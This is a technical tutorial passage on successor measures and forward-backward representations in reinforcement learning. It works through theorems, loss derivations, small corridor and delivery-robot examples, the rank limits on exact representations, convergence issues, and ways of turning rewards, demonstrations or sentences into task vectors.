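A robot that moves through a real building almost never returns to exactly the same position, so the expected number of visits to any single position is usually zero. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, therefore treat the table as a measure, which assigns a number to each set of states. The successor measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of visits to a set X after taking action a in state s:

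M^π(s, a, X) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr( s_{t+1} is in X | s, a, π )

If X is one room of the three-room corridor, this is an entry in Dayan's table. If X contains all states, every step ends in X, so the value is the sum of the discounts, 1/(1 − γ).

A network can't output a number for every possible set, but it can output a density. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the training data. The density of the successor measure relative to ρ is

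m^π(s, a, s′) = M^π(s, a, ds′) / ρ(ds′)

where ds′ stands for a tiny region around s′. The density is the number of visits to that region divided by the region's share of the data. If a region holds 1% of the recorded states and the policy makes 3 discounted visits to it, the density there averages 300.

Action-values then become averages over the data:

Q^π(s, a) = E_{s′ from ρ}[ m^π(s, a, s′) r(s′) ]

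An agent can estimate such an average by sampling recorded states, without a formula for ρ. However, the density exists only if the data cover every region the policy visits.

Another difficulty arises when an action always leads to the same next position. All of that step's probability then sits on one point, where the density has an infinitely tall spike that a network can only approximate with a smooth bump. Touati and Ollivier start counting at the current state, so their density has a spike there even when the dynamics are noisy. Touati and colleagues later moved the start to the next state, the convention used here. Touati and Ollivier prove that a smoothed approximation can still give nearly optimal policies if the reward changes gradually from state to state.

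### Two conditions and a theorem

An FB representation consists of two functions, F(s, a, z) and B(s′), that each return a vector of d numbers. The task vector z also has d entries and selects a policy π_z. The representation is exact if two conditions hold for every z:

1. M^{π_z}(s, a, ds′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(ds′)
2. π_z(s) = argmax_a F(s, a, z)·z

The first condition sets the inner product of F and B equal to the density. F is the forward part because it summarizes where the agent goes from s, and B is the backward part because it summarizes how the agent can get to s′. Only F depends on z, so all policies share the same B.

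For a new reward r, the agent computes

z_r = E_{s from ρ}[ r(s) B(s) ]

and follows π_{z_r}. Touati and Ollivier's theorem says that this policy is optimal for r. To prove it, start with the value of an arbitrary policy π_z under r:

Q_r^{π_z}(s, a) = E_{s′ from ρ}[ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) r(s′) ] = F(s, a, z)·z_r

The first step uses the first condition. The second step takes F out of the average, because F does not depend on s′. When z = z_r, the action-values of π_{z_r} are F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, and by the second condition π_{z_r} always takes the action that maximizes them. A policy that is greedy for its own action-values satisfies the equation that Q-learning solves, so it is optimal.

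The proof only requires the reward to be bounded, not to be a weighted sum of features. If the reward is nonzero at only one state, z_r is a multiple of B at that state, so B also gives the task vector for reaching any goal.

As with universal successor features, the agent can also apply GPI to the policies for several vectors z. Touati and Ollivier suggest doing this when z_r is unlike any vector used in training, though they did not need it in their experiments.

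A designer who knows that rewards will depend only on the robot's position can give B only the position as input, while F still receives the full state. The theorem then covers every reward function of position, including nonlinear ones. Successor features that use the coordinates x and y as features cover only rewards that are weighted sums of x and y, which was the problem in the maze.

### The corridor with exact numbers

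Exact representations exist when there are finitely many states. B(s) can be a vector with one entry per state, equal to 1/√ρ(s) in the entry for s and 0 elsewhere. F(s, a, z) can be the (s, a) row of the successor table for π_z, with the entry for each state s′ divided by √ρ(s′). The inner product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) is then M^{π_z}(s, a, s′)/ρ(s′), as the first condition requires.

Suppose 4/9 of the recorded states in the corridor are in the kitchen, 4/9 in the hall and 1/9 in the workshop. The square roots are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so

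B(kitchen) = (1.5, 0, 0), B(hall) = (0, 1.5, 0), B(workshop) = (0, 0, 3)

The owner pays 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 3 for the workshop. Averaging reward times B over the data gives

z_r = 4/9 × 1 × (1.5, 0, 0) + 1/9 × 3 × (0, 0, 3) = (2/3, 0, 1)

With γ = 0.5, the policy for this vector is "always right". Its successor table and F are:

| Room and action | Visits (kitchen, hall, workshop) | F(s, a, z_r) | F·z_r |
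|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, left | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.75, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| kitchen, right | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1.5, 3) | 3 |
| hall, left | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.75, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| hall, right | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 6) | 6 |
| workshop, left | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1.5, 3) | 3 |
| workshop, right | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 6) | 6 |

The last column contains the exact Q-values. For example, going right from the hall leads to a reward of 3 on every step, so its Q-value is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. Going right has the higher value in every room, so the policy agrees with the table.

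Together, the two conditions rule out the mistake from the first section that kept the robot in the kitchen. If F contained the table for "always left" at this z, F would violate the first condition. In the hall, going right has the higher value in that table, so the greedy policy would go right, but the table describes a robot that goes left.

For any other z, we divide each entry by √ρ(s) to get a reward, find an optimal policy for that reward and use its table for F. Touati and Ollivier prove existence with nearly the same construction. They let rewards depend on actions too, so they need one dimension per state-action pair, whereas three are enough here. The construction is impractical because it requires solving every task in advance.

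### One round of training

Training has to find F and B without solving the tasks one by one. One round, in the version of Touati and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, s₁) and a task vector z for each.
2. Pair each transition with states s′ taken from the other transitions in the batch.
3. Find the action a₁ that π_z takes in s₁.
4. Adjust F and B to reduce the Bellman loss and a penalty that normalizes B.
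5. Adjust the policy network, if there is one, and update the target copies of F and B.

Half of the vectors z are random directions scaled to length √d. The other half are B(s) for random recorded states s, each representing the task of reaching s. A batch has 1,024 transitions, so step 2 produces more than a million pairs from it.

The loss comes from the Bellman equation for the successor measure:

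M^π(s, a, X) = Pr( s₁ is in X | s, a ) + γ E[ M^π(s₁, a₁, X) ]

Replace M with the model F·B ρ, move everything to one side, divide by ρ and take the average square. This gives

L(F, B) = E[ ( F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z)·B̄(s′) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s₁) ] + constant

F̄ and B̄ are the target copies, which the update treats as fixed. Before expansion, the square also contained the probability of the next state divided by ρ. Expanding the square turns one of the terms with this ratio into an average over observed next states, which is the second expectation. The other terms with the ratio depend only on the target copies and the dynamics, so they are part of the constant.

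Every term that matters for training is an average over recorded data. The first expectation pulls the predicted density at a random state s′ toward γ times the density predicted from the next state. The second raises the prediction for the state the agent has just entered. Since every transition enters some state, each one provides information, even when the agent would almost never reach a chosen goal by chance.

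One step in the corridor shows that the two parts of the loss balance correctly. Under "always right", the robot goes from the hall to the workshop. The target copies already have the correct densities from the workshop, which are 0 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 2/(1/9) = 18 for the workshop. If m is the prediction for the workshop, the terms of the loss that contain m are 1/9 × (m − 0.5 × 18)² − 2m. Their sum is smallest at m = 9 + 9 = 18, or 18 × 1/9 = 2 visits, as in the table. The predictions for the other two rooms go to 0.

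The target copies of F and B are moving averages that keep 99% of their old values at each update, so the training target changes only slightly each time F and B are adjusted.

Step 4 includes a penalty because the loss determines only the product F·B. For example, doubling B and halving F leaves every predicted density unchanged. More generally, multiplying B by any invertible matrix has no effect if F and z change to match. The penalty removes most of this freedom by pushing the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the data toward the identity matrix. In the corridor, this average already equals the identity exactly.

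With a few discrete actions, the agent can compute F(s, a, z)·z for each and choose the action with the largest value. Touati and Ollivier used a slightly randomized version of this rule during training. A simulated body with a dozen motors has a continuous range of actions, so the agent cannot try them all. Touati and colleagues therefore train a policy network that takes s and z and returns an action, adjusting it to increase F(s, a, z)·z. This optimization tends to find actions whose values F overestimates. To counter this, they train two copies of F, use the lower estimate, and add noise to the actions.

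They also added a second loss that covers only F(s, a, z)·z, like the one they use for successor features. It made only a modest difference, and it cannot replace the full loss because FB needs the full loss to train B.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, describe the FB loss as regression onto the density, with a target that comes partly from the agent's own estimates. They identify a circular dependence as the main difficulty. F has to predict the consequences of π_z, but π_z is greedy for F, so each improvement in F can change the policy it has to evaluate. The usual proof that repeated evaluation converges therefore does not carry over.

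### Why F and B do not collapse to zero

Touati and colleagues point out that the all-zero solution, which can ruin learned successor features, does not satisfy the FB conditions. If F = B = 0, the predicted number of visits to every state would be zero, but the true successor measure always sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the corridor.

The loss shows the same thing. If we leave out the constant and assume the target copies are zero, the loss is 0 when F and B are also zero. It falls to 1 − 2 = −1 when their product is 1 for every pair of states. If training could only produce constants, the product would settle at 1/(1 − γ), which is equivalent to predicting that the agent's future states are distributed like the training data. This prediction is crude but still contains some information.

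FB avoids the collapse because its target contains the next state, which the network cannot change, instead of learned features. (At exactly F = B = 0, the gradient of the loss happens to be zero, so training could in principle get stuck there. But almost any small disturbance leads away from that point, and Touati and colleagues also fix the length of B at √d.)

### F as successor features of B

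FB does not leave successor features behind. Let C be the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the data, and define rescaled features φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s). The successor features of φ under π_z are the integral of φ over the successor measure. Using the first condition,

ψ(s, a, z) = E_{s′ from ρ}[ C⁻¹ B(s′) B(s′)ᵀ F(s, a, z) ] = C⁻¹ C F(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)

So F gives the successor features of the rescaled B, and once training has normalized B, C is the identity and no rescaling is needed. In the corridor, a robot that goes right from the hall enters the workshop on every step. B(workshop) is (0, 0, 3), and its discounted sum over those steps is (0, 0, 6), the same as F in the table. Regressing r on φ also gives exactly the task vector z_r, so at test time an FB agent behaves like an agent that uses universal successor features with φ.

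The theorem covers every reward, but in a continuous world no finite d satisfies its first condition exactly. z has only d entries, so it cannot distinguish all reward functions. **With finite d, π_{z_r} is guaranteed to be exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B**, meaning weighted sums of its entries. For any other reward, if F fits the given B as well as possible, π_{z_r} is optimal for r_B, the closest reward in that span. Touati and Ollivier bound the resulting loss by 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between r and r_B.

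For example, suppose that in the corridor B has only two entries, one for the kitchen and one for the workshop, so that B(hall) = (0, 0). The rewards (1, 0, 3) still give the right policy. But if the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 5 in the hall, z_r is (2/3, 0), the same as when only the kitchen has a reward. A robot in the kitchen therefore stays there and collects 2 in total, when it could collect 7.33 by walking back and forth between the kitchen and the hall.

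FB therefore has the same kind of limit as universal successor features with d features. Its advantage is that one loss trains F and B together, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate criterion for the features. The loss selects features that are good for predicting where the policies π_z go, which may not be the features needed for the owner's rewards.

Touati and Ollivier also bound the effect of errors in the density. If the predicted density for π_{z_r} is off by at most ε on average over the data, from every starting state and action, the policy's return falls short of optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 reduces the return by at most 3 out of a possible 100. However, the density averages 100, so an error of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand. An error of 1% would give a bound of 300, which is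 uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible return. The bound shows that performance degrades gradually as training gets worse, but it is too loose to certify a trained network.

### The 2021 experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in a four-room grid, a continuous maze, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In the game, F took the screen images as input, and B took only the character's position. Each goal was one of 148 positions, which the agent had to reach while avoiding the monsters. They compared FB with a goal-conditioned deep Q-network, which was trained specifically to reach goals, and ran every method with three random seeds.

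With enough dimensions, FB matched the specialized network at reaching goals, but with 25 dimensions, the agent in the grid often stopped next to its goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the specialized network failed completely until the experimenters added hindsight experience replay, which relabels past attempts with goals the agent reached by accident. Even with this addition, the network learned more slowly than FB.

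They then gave the trained agents tasks that goal-conditioned networks cannot take on after training. For the task of reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden places, they subtracted a multiple of B at those places from B at the goal. For the task of reaching the nearer of two goals, they added B at the two goals. The second task is a good test of the method because its optimal values are not the sum of the values for the separate goals, so F must produce a different policy for the combined vector. The agents solved both tasks in the example trajectories, but the paper gave no success rates for these tasks. The experiments established that one trained representation could handle goals and some combinations of goals, with discrete actions and mostly small state spaces.

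### The proto successor measure

FB compresses a reward into z before it selects a policy. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, keep the full reward and search for a policy's visits directly. They rely on the fact that visits obey a conservation law. The discounted time an agent spends in a state equals a fixed amount for starting there plus γ times the time that flows in from other states. These equations are linear and do not mention a policy, so all solutions have the form

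M^π = b + c₁Φ₁ + c₂Φ₂ + … + c_kΦ_k

The functions b and Φ₁ to Φ_k depend only on the dynamics. A policy enters only through its weights c₁ to c_k. (The paper writes w for these, which here stands for reward weights.)

A variant of their two-state example shows how the search works. A kitchen and a workshop are next to each other, and in each the robot can stay or switch rooms. It starts in the kitchen, with γ = 0.5. Let c₁ be the share of discounted time it spends staying in the kitchen, and c₂ the share it spends staying in the workshop, counting from the first moment. The conservation law determines the rest:

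| Room and action | Share of discounted time |
|---|---|
| kitchen, stay | c₁ |
| workshop, stay | c₂ |
| kitchen, switch | (2 − 2c₁ − c₂)/3 |
| workshop, switch | (1 − c₁ − 2c₂)/3 |

Because no share can be negative, (c₁, c₂) must lie in a triangle. The corner (0, 0) corresponds to always switching, (1, 0) to staying in the kitchen, and (0, 0.5) to moving to the workshop and staying there. If each moment in the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and each moment in the workshop gives 3, the average reward is (5 − 2c₁ + 2c₂)/3. This equals 1.67, 1 and 2 at the three corners, respectively, so the robot should move to the workshop and stay there. A different reward changes the coefficients in this formula but not the triangle.

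In larger environments, a network has to learn b and the functions Φ. Agarwal and colleagues train it on random policies, each identified by a number. The number and a code for the current state together determine the policy's action, so the agent can evaluate an enormous number of policies without storing them. A second network maps the number to the weights c. The loss is essentially the FB loss, but none of these policies is greedy with respect to the network's own estimates, so training avoids the circular dependence. On a simulated arm, FB's performance dropped during training, while their method remained stable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that FB's performance dropped because its greedy policies led to overestimated values.

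Training on random policies probably makes the network less accurate for the policies that many tasks require. The choice of training policies would not matter if the basis were exact, but a network with a limited number of functions will fit the policies it was trained on. A random policy picks its action in each state independently of the others, so an agent following it mostly wanders. Many tasks require a policy that keeps going in one direction, and in a corridor of 100 rooms, the chance that a random policy always goes right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

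The other drawback is that, at test time, the agent has to search for the weights c that maximize the reward while keeping the predicted visits non-negative for every state and action. It enforces this constraint with penalties that grow where it is violated. Because of this search, the method fails the instant-extraction test of Di Ventura and colleagues, which FB passes.

For simulated bodies with continuous actions, Agarwal and colleagues also require each function Φ to split into one factor for the current state and action and another for the future state. The second factor then provides features for rewards, and the first provides a basis for their successor features. These results therefore seem to be evidence about the learned features more than about the search over unrestricted visits. They too leave open how many basis functions an environment needs. Too few miss details of the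 dynamics, while too many require more computation and may overfit.

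## Why a finite representation cannot serve every reward

Suppose the delivery robot's owner pays 1 for x, the load of 0.9 kg of food from the depot, and nothing for any other step. The best plan is to go to the depot and take x, which is worth 0.9 from the start. The robot has perfect universal successor features for food and tools, and it knows the reward of all six steps. Least-squares regression gives w = (0.394, −0.103), which fits the rewards as follows:

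| Step | Actual reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| s, A | 0 | 0.394 |
| s, B | 0 | −0.103 |
| s, M | 0 | 0 |
| m, x | 1 | 0.355 |
| m, y | 0 | −0.093 |
| m, u | 0 | 0.233 |

Under the fitted rewards, A is worth 0.394 and fetching x is worth 0.9 × 0.355 = 0.319, so the robot takes A and earns 0. More data would not help, because regression on this reward gives food a positive weight no matter how often each step appears in the data. The features of x are 0.9 times those of A, so A has a higher fitted value than x whenever that weight is positive.

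The robot has the right policy, since with z = (−1, −2) it goes to the depot and takes x, as the table of universal successor features showed. It fails because the linear translation of the reward into a task vector never produces that z. FB representations also translate rewards linearly, but they learn their features, and by Touati and Ollivier's theorem an exact representation gives an optimal policy for every reward. The remaining questions are how many dimensions an exact representation needs and whether training finds it.

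### How many dimensions exactness requires

Zheng and colleagues answer the first question for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let n be the number of state-action pairs. They count visits to pairs rather than states, beginning with the current pair, so that rewards can depend on actions. Apart from a constant factor, their argument is:

1. For one fixed policy, the table of expected visits is the n × n matrix M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next.
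2. This matrix has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others.
3. Dividing each column by its share of the data, which turns visits into densities, leaves the rank unchanged.
4. With d dimensions, FB writes the table as an n × d matrix times a d × n matrix. The rank of such a product is at most d.
5. An exact representation therefore needs d ≥ n.

The rank is full because the Bellman equation can be rearranged to r = Q − γPQ, so the values under a known policy determine the reward. A table of lower rank would give some different rewards the same values for every state-action pair, which this equation rules out.

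The four-room grid with 104 cells and four actions has 416 state-action pairs, so exact FB needs at least 416 dimensions. The corridor has six pairs, but three dimensions were enough because the rewards depended only on the room the robot entered. With continuous states, the number of pairs n is infinite, and a larger network does not help because it can only improve F and B for the given d.

The argument uses a single policy. The shortage of dimensions is thus already there before the agent has to represent a second one.

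If d is smaller than n, some nonzero reward gives z_r = 0. The agent then predicts a value of 0 for every action, although the optimal values generally differ from 0. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000, which is why Zheng and colleagues call the errors arbitrarily large. The size of the error is less serious than it sounds, because rescaling a reward this way doesn't change its optimal policy.

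A finite representation can still lead to suboptimal behavior. In the corridor with γ = 0.5 and the two-entry B from the previous section, B(hall) = (0, 0). A reward of 1 for entering the hall and a penalty of 1 for entering it therefore both give z = (0, 0), and the robot behaves identically under each. From the kitchen, the best plan under the reward is to keep returning to the hall, which earns 1.33. The best plan under the penalty is to stay in the kitchen, which earns 0. If the robot's policy makes v discounted visits to the hall, it falls short of the best plan by 1.33 − v under the reward and by v under the penalty. These losses add up to 1.33, so at least one of them is 0.67 or more, whatever the policy.

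A small representation can still be useful, because the rank argument concerns exact values, while an agent only needs to know which action is best. On the ring of twelve rooms, two features led the agent to every single goal although they fitted the reward poorly. Zheng and colleagues tested their own method with between 25 and 512 dimensions in four simulated environments, and more dimensions did not consistently improve performance. The proof rules out a finite representation that is exact for all rewards in a continuous world, but it does not establish how many of the rewards people actually specify would be served poorly.

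### Does training converge?

For a fixed policy, applying the Bellman update to two different value estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Such an update is called a γ-contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting estimate.

The FB update lacks this property. Zheng and colleagues prove this by rotating F and B together, which leaves every product F·B unchanged but changes F·z, and so can change the policy. The simplest example is multiplying both functions by −1. In the corridor, the predicted visits then stay the same, but the values F·z change sign, so the agent prefers the worst action.

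Two agents step from the kitchen to the hall, with rewards (1, 0, 3). From the hall, the original agent would go right. The predicted density for the workshop after that action is 18, so the training target is 0.5 × 18 = 9. The agent with reversed signs would go left, where the density is 4.5, so its target is 2.25. The targets differ even though the two agents started with identical predictions, which could not happen if the update were a contraction.

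The difficulty also arises without a rotation. Two actions can have almost the same value under z but lead to different states. A tiny change in F can then switch the agent from one action to the other, and the target for future visits changes abruptly. In ordinary Q-learning, the same switch is harmless because the target contains only the value, which is nearly equal for both actions.

None of this proves that FB diverges. Zheng and colleagues leave convergence as an open problem, noting that the FB update has several fixed points. They then examine how FB behaves in a very small environment.

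### The three-state experiment

The environment has three states and three actions. From the starting state, one action keeps the agent there and each of the other two leads to a state that the agent can never leave. Zheng and colleagues used nine dimensions, one per state-action pair, which met the rank condition. They also computed the current policy's visits exactly at each update, which removed sampling noise and errors from target copies. The discount factor was 0.9, training lasted 100,000 steps, and the results cover eight random seeds.

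FB's squared error in predicting visit densities settled at about 0.04. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the optimal one was about 0.01, where 0 means the distributions are identical. A further test checked whether multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant changed the values in the same way, as it should. FB's squared error on this test was about 0.0001.

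Zheng and colleagues take these errors as evidence that FB did not converge to an exact representation. The errors persisted when they repeated the experiment with learning rates from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, different degrees of randomness in the policy, another network design and the usual FB loss. The errors also persisted in a ring of five states with some random transitions.

The experiment shows that training can fail to produce an exact solution even with enough dimensions and exact targets. It is weaker evidence that the circular dependence between F and the policy caused the failure. The environment has only 27 policies that pick one action per state, so for a fixed B, an exact F is constant over whole regions of z and jumps between them. A small network that varies smoothly with z will miss those jumps even if its training has converged. The agent also chose actions by a softmax rule, which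 gives better actions a higher probability but never makes any action certain. Scaling a reward changes softmax probabilities, so even an exact solution for such policies could fail the scaling test slightly. A divergence of 0.01 means that the policies were close to optimal, regardless of any remaining error in the predicted visits.

### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues remove the circular dependence by learning only about the policy that generated the data. In their method, one-step FB, F no longer receives z as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the recorded data instead of from π_z. The task vector is still the average of reward times B, and the agent still chooses the action that maximizes F(s, a)·z_r.

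In one-step FB, the target no longer moves, so F and B only have to factor one fixed table. All of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps in the three-state environment. The comparison with FB is uneven, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, because the two methods are trained toward different solutions. One-step FB had to fit a single 9 × 9 table, while FB had to fit one for every z.

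One-step FB gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy. F(s, a)·z_r is the value of taking action a and then following the policy that collected the data, so the agent makes one greedy improvement on that policy. Suppose the delivery robot's data came from a policy that chose x, y and u equally often in the depot, and the representation has enough dimensions to be exact. If only x is rewarded, with a reward of 1, going to the depot is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and A and B are worth 0. The robot therefore goes to the depot, takes x and earns the full 0.9 that it missed with the food and tool features.

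Now suppose the owner sets the reward to 1 for u and −1 for x or y. The predicted value of going to the depot is 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.3, because the recorded policy would usually take x or y there. The robot therefore stays with A or B and earns 0, although it would have picked u in the depot and earned 0.9. This is the familiar limit of predictions for a single policy, and Di Ventura and colleagues point out that it remains even if the data contain every step the agent needs.

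One-step FB outperformed FB on average in Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, but the rank argument still applies to it. B has d entries, so if d is too small, z is 0 for some nonzero rewards.

### Where the error comes from

FB, universal successor features and GPI can all fall short of the optimum, but for different reasons. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the total loss of each method by a sum of up to three terms. Inference error arises when the agent cannot carry out the ideal calculation, for example because its library lacks the right policy. Reward error arises when the task description loses information about the reward. Approximation error is the difference between the learned predictions and those the method defines as correct.

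| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | distance from w to the nearest solved task | misfit between r and φ·w | errors in ψ for the stored policies |
| Universal successor features | none | misfit between r and φ·w | errors in ψ at w |
| FB | visits that F·B cannot express | none as a separate term | errors in the learned F and B |
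| Direct representations | none | differences between rewards with the same description | errors in Q for that description |

In the example at the start of this section, the robot's loss comes entirely from reward error, because its successor features are exact and its family of policies contains an optimal policy for φ·w. The largest reward error on any step is 1 − 0.355 = 0.645. The reward-error term in the bound is 2/(1 − γ) times this, or 12.9, while the actual loss is 0.9.

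When two rewards share a task vector because B has too few entries, the agent loses information about the reward, just as it does with successor features. FB's reward error is still listed as "none" because Di Ventura and colleagues count this loss as inference error. They do so because FB's definition does not require rewards to be weighted sums of features, but they note that the two kinds of error are closely related.

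In a test in the four-room grid, adding dimensions shifted the error from one source to another. The reward error of both successor-feature methods fell to zero because the features eventually described every cell separately. FB's largest error, the part of the visits that F·B could not express, also fell. But the approximation errors of FB and universal successor features rose because each had to generalize over a larger space of tasks. FB's total error was similar to that of the other two methods.

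Unfamiliar rewards increase the approximation error of FB and universal successor features, because the networks were trained on few similar task vectors. With a library of policies, the predictions stay as accurate as before, but the library is more likely to lack the right policy.

The test provides little evidence about the convergence problem because Di Ventura and colleagues calculated B directly from the visits of the training policies instead of using the usual FB training loop.

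### Features that depend on the task

Adding dimensions is not the only way to describe more rewards. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, let later features depend on what earlier features have revealed about the task. They split z and B into blocks and compute the blocks in order:

z₁ = E[ r(s) B₁(s) ]

z₂ = E[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ]

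z₃ = E[ r(s) B₃(s, z₁, z₂) ]

and so on. Each block is an average over the data, as in ordinary FB, but the complete translation from r to z is no longer linear. Features of this kind are called auto-regressive.

For example, suppose a building has 100 rooms in ten wings of ten. The first ten entries of z give the total reward in each wing, and the next ten give the reward in each room of the wing with the highest total. These 20 numbers exactly describe any non-negative reward that lies within one wing, including a reward for any single room. By contrast, weighted sums of 20 fixed features can reproduce at most 20 of the 100 single-room rewards. But if rooms in two different wings have rewards, z gives the agent only the total for one of those wings, without the reward in each room.

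Cetin and colleagues prove that the FB theorem still holds if F(s, a, z)·B(s′, z) equals the density of visits for every z. They also prove that two blocks are enough to represent any translation of rewards into task vectors. In the delivery example, a nonlinear translation could translate the reward for x alone into z = (−1, −2), and the robot would earn 0.9 instead of 0 with the same two features.

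They give another reason for letting B depend on z. When γ is close to 1, most of the discounted visits come long after the start, so where the agent began hardly matters and policies differ mainly in where they end up. Ordinary FB has to describe all these destinations with the same B, while the auto-regressive version can adapt B to each policy.

The rank argument still applies to the auto-regressive version, because it holds for a single policy. For any one z, F·B has rank at most d, so this version cannot predict all visits exactly with fewer than n dimensions. But it covers a larger and more varied set of rewards with the same number of dimensions, and it can fit the rewards that lead to a given z more closely.

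Experiments with four or eight blocks showed a moderate gain. Cetin and colleagues report a 15% relative improvement for reaching goals with a simulated robot arm. Most of the benefit came on tasks that required spatial precision or differed from the behavior in the data. Training has higher variance than training ordinary FB, and computing z, which is done once per task, takes several passes through the network for B. Changes to how the agent learned from recorded data often mattered far more. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the limited range of rewards was not the main obstacle in the environments they tested, which fits the finding that extra dimensions did not reliably help one-step FB.

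### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Even an exact FB representation covers only objectives that add up rewards over time. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants half of all runs to end with A and half with B, and measures failure by the squared distance between the actual shares and (0.5, 0.5). A robot that always takes A has shares (1, 0) and a failure score of 0.5. Always taking B or always going to the depot also scores 0.5. Flipping a fair coin to choose between A and B scores 0.

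No reward can make a coin flip between A and B better than both, because its expected return is the average of theirs. The policies in an FB family choose the action with the highest value, so randomizing is unnecessary.

Soft FB, a variant from 2026, addresses such objectives by training randomized policies that favor actions with higher values. Suppose A and B each have a value of 1 and the depot has a value of 0. If the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(5Q), it takes A in about 49.8% of runs and B in another 49.8%, and the failure score is almost 0.

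The formula for z_r does not apply to an objective like this, since there is no single reward to average over the data. The agent must find a suitable z another way, for example by comparing the visits it predicts for different task vectors. Those predictions still come from a finite number of dimensions, so randomized policies let an agent pursue more kinds of objectives but do not remove the limit on how precisely it can represent them.

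## Giving the agent its goal

After training, the agent has a family of policies π_z, and the user picks one by supplying a task vector z. Users usually start with something other than z, such as a reward function, scored examples, a picture of the desired result, a recording of the task being done, or a sentence describing it. A behavioral foundation model is an agent that trains without task rewards and can then produce a policy from several of these types of input.

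### Rewards, labels and goal states

With an explicit reward function, the agent can score its recorded states itself. An FB agent averages reward times B over them. An agent with universal successor features uses regression:

z = E[ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ φ(s) r(s) ]

Once training has normalized B, the two calculations agree, and both lose any part of the reward that the features cannot express.

If the owner can only score examples, the same formulas apply to the labelled states, and the agent has to infer the reward everywhere else. Experiments commonly use 10,000 to 50,000 labels, which take very little computation to produce in a simulator. In a real building, someone has to provide the labels. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that judging success from a single camera image can be difficult and expensive.

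A goal state g needs no labels, because B gives its task vector directly:

z = B(g)

A goal state leaves out everything about the route, including what to avoid on the way. It can also specify too much. If the goal state is a robot next to a shelf with its arm raised, the raised arm is part of the goal even if the owner only cares that the robot is next to the shelf.

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used the same network and policies with three formulas to move a simulated human body into 50 target poses. With z = B(g), 50.0% of attempts succeeded. Averaging B over the 100 recorded states closest to the pose gave 16.4%, and regression on a score for closeness gave 14.4%.

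### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a sequence of states, and the agent doesn't need to know which actions produced them. Let ρ_E be the distribution of states in the demonstration. One way to reward resemblance is r(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), which is high in states that the demonstration visits more often than the training data. The FB formula then gives

z = E_{s from ρ}[ B(s) ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) ] = E_{s from ρ_E}[ B(s) ]

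The agent only has to average B over the demonstrated states, but the average loses their order. Suppose someone shows the corridor robot a repeated patrol from the kitchen through the hall to the workshop and back. A quarter of the demonstrated states are in the kitchen, half in the hall and a quarter in the workshop. With the exact B from the earlier example, z is (0.375, 0.75, 0.75), which corresponds to rewards of 0.56, 1.13 and 2.25 for the three rooms. The robot therefore walks to the workshop and stays there.

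To preserve the order, the agent can recompute z at every step from the next few states of the demonstration:

z_t ∝ B(s_{t+1}) + B(s_{t+2}) + … + B(s_{t+L+1})

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) uses this moving window for motion tracking. With a window of one state, the corridor robot would follow the patrol exactly. However, the window moves on even if the robot falls behind, and z contains no information about why the demonstrator was patrolling.

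### Sentences

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, turn a sentence into a demonstration:

1. A video model generates a sequence of images from the sentence.
2. For each image, the agent finds the most similar observation in its own records and looks up the body state stored with it.
3. The agent treats these states as a demonstration and computes z from them.

An encoder pretrained on internet video maps video clips and sentences to the same kind of code. The video model learns to reconstruct the agent's recordings from their codes, so nobody has to caption the recordings. At test time, the video model receives the code of the sentence instead.

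Each step can lose part of the request. The code may omit details, and the video may show movements that the agent's body cannot make. The lookup replaces each image with something the agent has already recorded, so an unfamiliar pose becomes the nearest familiar one. A single image does not show speed, so the agent usually compares groups of four consecutive images.

The third step uses the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ as the reward. The reason is an identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states that a policy visits, ρ_π, and those in the demonstration:

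KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ) − E_{s from ρ_π}[ log( ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) ) ]

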